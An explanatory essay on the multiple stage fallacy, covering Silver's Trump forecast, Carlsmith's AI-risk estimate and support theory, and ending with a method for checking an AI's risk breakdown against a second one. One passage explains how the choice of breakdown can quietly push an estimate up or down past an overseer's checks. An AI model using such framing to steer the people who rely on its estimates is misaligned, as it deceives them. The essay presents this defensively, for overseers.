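In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that people who multiply the probabilities of many stages tend to get too low a result because they make three errors. They don't fully imagine how much they would have learned if the earlier stages had happened. They forget that an event can happen without some of the stages. And they avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%, so every stage they add lowers the result.

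The main example is a forecast from August 2015, when Nate Silver, a statistician known for predicting elections, gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* lists the six stages that Silver thought Trump had to survive: the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, winnowing, delegate accumulation and the endgame. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance of surviving each, and 0.5⁶ is about 1.6%.

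Trump won, but that alone doesn't prove the forecast was bad, because events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. Yudkowsky makes a better comparison, with prediction markets, where people bet on such events. By late March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave him 74%.

An invented model illustrates the first error. Suppose there was a 10% chance that Trump had deep support, in which case he had a 90% chance of passing each stage. Otherwise, he was a fad and had a 45% chance at each stage. His chance of passing the first stage is then 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 45%, or about 50%, as in Silver's forecast. But each stage he passes makes it more likely that he has deep support.

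| Stage | Every stage at 50% | Updated after each stage he passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 59% |
| 4 | 50% | 66% |
| 5 | 50% | 74% |
| 6 | 50% | 80% |
| All six | 1.6% | 6.1% |
| Last two, after passing four | 25% | 59% |

Someone who checked each stage separately might find 50% reasonable every time. The error is treating the stages as unrelated when one hidden fact, the depth of Trump's support, affects them all. In this model, that error makes the total almost four times too low.

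The markets' 74% isn't quite the chance Silver should have given Trump in August of winning the nomination if he passed four stages, because by March traders had also seen months of polls and the size of his victories. But the forecast had another fault. According to Arbital, Trump won so many delegates in the fifth stage that there was no fight at the convention, so he never needed the sixth. Dropping that stage doubles Silver's product to 3.1%.

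In a later post quoted in Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, Silver admitted to a more basic problem, which was that the early forecasts weren't based on a statistical model. Fortune (2016) reports that he still gave Trump only a 12 or 13% chance in early January. *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* (Wang, 2016) discusses Silver's claim that 10 to 12% would have been a reasonable starting figure. That is about six times the staged estimate, but Silver made the claim in hindsight.

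Some people dispute that this is a fallacy. Jeff Kaufman had multiplied the probabilities of many steps to estimate the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that doctors could one day revive people frozen after death. Yudkowsky called the result an egregious example of the fallacy. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that he had wanted cryonics to work and had decided beforehand what probability would make him sign up. He still thought such models were useful because building them makes people think through the steps. Commenters under Yudkowsky's post said that the name encourages people to dismiss any long breakdown without finding an error in it.

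### Survival can have steps too

Nate Soares, one of the twelve reviewers, applied the objection to Carlsmith's estimate in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He pointed out that people who want to seem reasonably uncertain will choose probabilities around 50% for each step. With n steps, their answer tends towards 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the question, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% falls between these numbers, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the method.

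This can't be the whole explanation, since people using the same six premises reached totals from 0.00002% to 69%. Adding steps lowers the total for people who choose middling probabilities, and Soares mostly didn't. Soares's estimate was 77% with three steps and 69% with six, a small difference in the predicted direction.

In an appendix, Carlsmith also estimated the risk in three steps. He gave a 65% chance that the AI would be feasible, 35% that it would be hard to make safe, and 20% that it would then cause a catastrophe. These multiply to 4.6%, slightly less than the six-step total. But he had tried to keep his versions consistent with each other, and he admitted that he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises, so the close match is only weak evidence that the number of steps didn't matter.

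Soares proposed a different test, which was to break down survival instead of catastrophe. Suppose humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, if making AI safe turns out to be fairly easy, and if researchers take the problem seriously and handle it competently. Someone trying to be moderate might give these 50%, 75% and 60%:

0.50 × 0.75 × 0.60 = 22.5%

These aren't Soares's own estimates, but they look about as reasonable as Carlsmith's. Someone who accepted both lists would put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and the chance of survival at 22.5%. One of the two must happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%.

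In his replies, published alongside the review, Carlsmith agreed that such breakdowns were worth comparing but rejected the idea that long ones are always suspect. Some events require many separate things to happen. For example, the chance that someone wins the lottery and is soon afterwards struck by lightning while a shark eats them should be tiny. He thinks the skill lies in choosing steps that match how the event would come about. A hidden fact that affects several steps, such as whether Trump is an effective campaigner, should be its own step.

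Carlsmith also found the weak point in the survival list, which is the assumption that humanity needs all three things. It might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, for instance. If it had a 50% chance of surviving even when at least one of the three was missing, its total chance would be

22.5% + 0.50 × 77.5% = 61%

So the survival list leaves out a fourth number, the chance of surviving even if one of the steps fails, which amounts to assuming it is zero. That number matters more than any of the three on the list. Carlsmith's list likewise assumes there is no chance of a catastrophe unless every premise is true. That assumption is more reasonable, because it's hard to imagine humanity losing power to AI without most of his premises being true. He doubted that other routes made up more than half of the risk.

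Carlsmith's list is more vulnerable to the other error, missing a hidden fact that affects several premises. He agreed that there might be facts like this, such as very rapid progress in AI or governments that generally cope badly. Either would make several of the later premises more likely at once, which is hard to allow for fully when estimating the premises one at a time.

### Listing the ways it could happen

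A breakdown can also push a probability up. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) explained why in *Support Theory*. They argued that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems, and the judged probability of A as opposed to B is

support for A / (support for A + support for B)

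When someone splits a hypothesis into a list of specific possibilities, the support for the items usually adds up to more than the support for the hypothesis as a whole, because the list reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked and makes the others more vivid.

In one of their experiments, Stanford students estimated the chance that a randomly chosen death in the United States was due to natural causes. The average answer was 58%. When students gave separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the averages added up to 73%. The true figure was over 90%, so listing the causes separately made the total more accurate. But listing unnatural causes separately also raised the estimates for those, which were already too high.

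An estimator can therefore raise or lower a risk estimate without giving any number that looks wrong. The estimate tends to fall when the estimator lists the things that must all happen before a disaster, and to rise when they list the different ways a disaster could happen. Changing the list can also shift the estimate much more than the small biases in individual values that an overseer might look for.

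### Asking for a second breakdown

Suppose a city asks an AI how likely it is that a project to replace old water pipes will finish late. The AI lists what would have to happen for that:

| Needed for the project to be late | Chance |
|---|---|
| A serious problem arises | 60% |
| The spare time in the schedule doesn't cover it | 50% |
| Extra crews can't make up the rest | 50% |
| **Late** | **15%** |

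The official could look up each of these numbers and find nothing wrong. Instead, they ask a fresh copy of the AI, which hasn't seen the first list, what would have to go right for the project to finish on time:

| Needed for the project to be on time | Chance |
|---|---|
| Permits arrive on schedule | 85% |
| The pipes arrive on schedule | 90% |
| Workers find no unexpected cables underground | 80% |
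| The weather is good enough | 85% |
| Enough workers are available | 90% |
| **On time** | **47%** |

The second list implies a 53% chance of being late, more than three times the first answer. The lists nearly agree on how often something goes wrong (60% in the first, an implied 53% in the second). Their answers differ because every problem makes the project late in the second list, but only a quarter of problems do in the first.

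The official couldn't tell from either list that this was the important question, but can now look for evidence on it. If half of the past projects on record with a serious problem still finished on time, the chance of being late is about 30%, and both breakdowns were misleading. The records would also reflect whether problems tend to occur together, whereas the second list multiplies its five numbers as if the problems were unrelated.

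The second breakdown has to divide the question differently. Splitting the first list into smaller steps would keep its assumptions and probably lower the total. An easy way to get a different list is to reverse the question, as Soares did, and estimate the probability that the event doesn't happen. The estimator can then check whether the two totals add up to 100%, as they should. The estimator could also list separate routes to the event, or make a hidden common cause the first step and estimate the other steps with and without it, as in the model of Trump's support.

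Using a fresh copy of the AI also prevents it from adjusting the second total to match the first. If the totals differ and no records can settle the question, as with Carlsmith's, it is better for the overseer to report both totals and the assumption that makes them differ than to average them.
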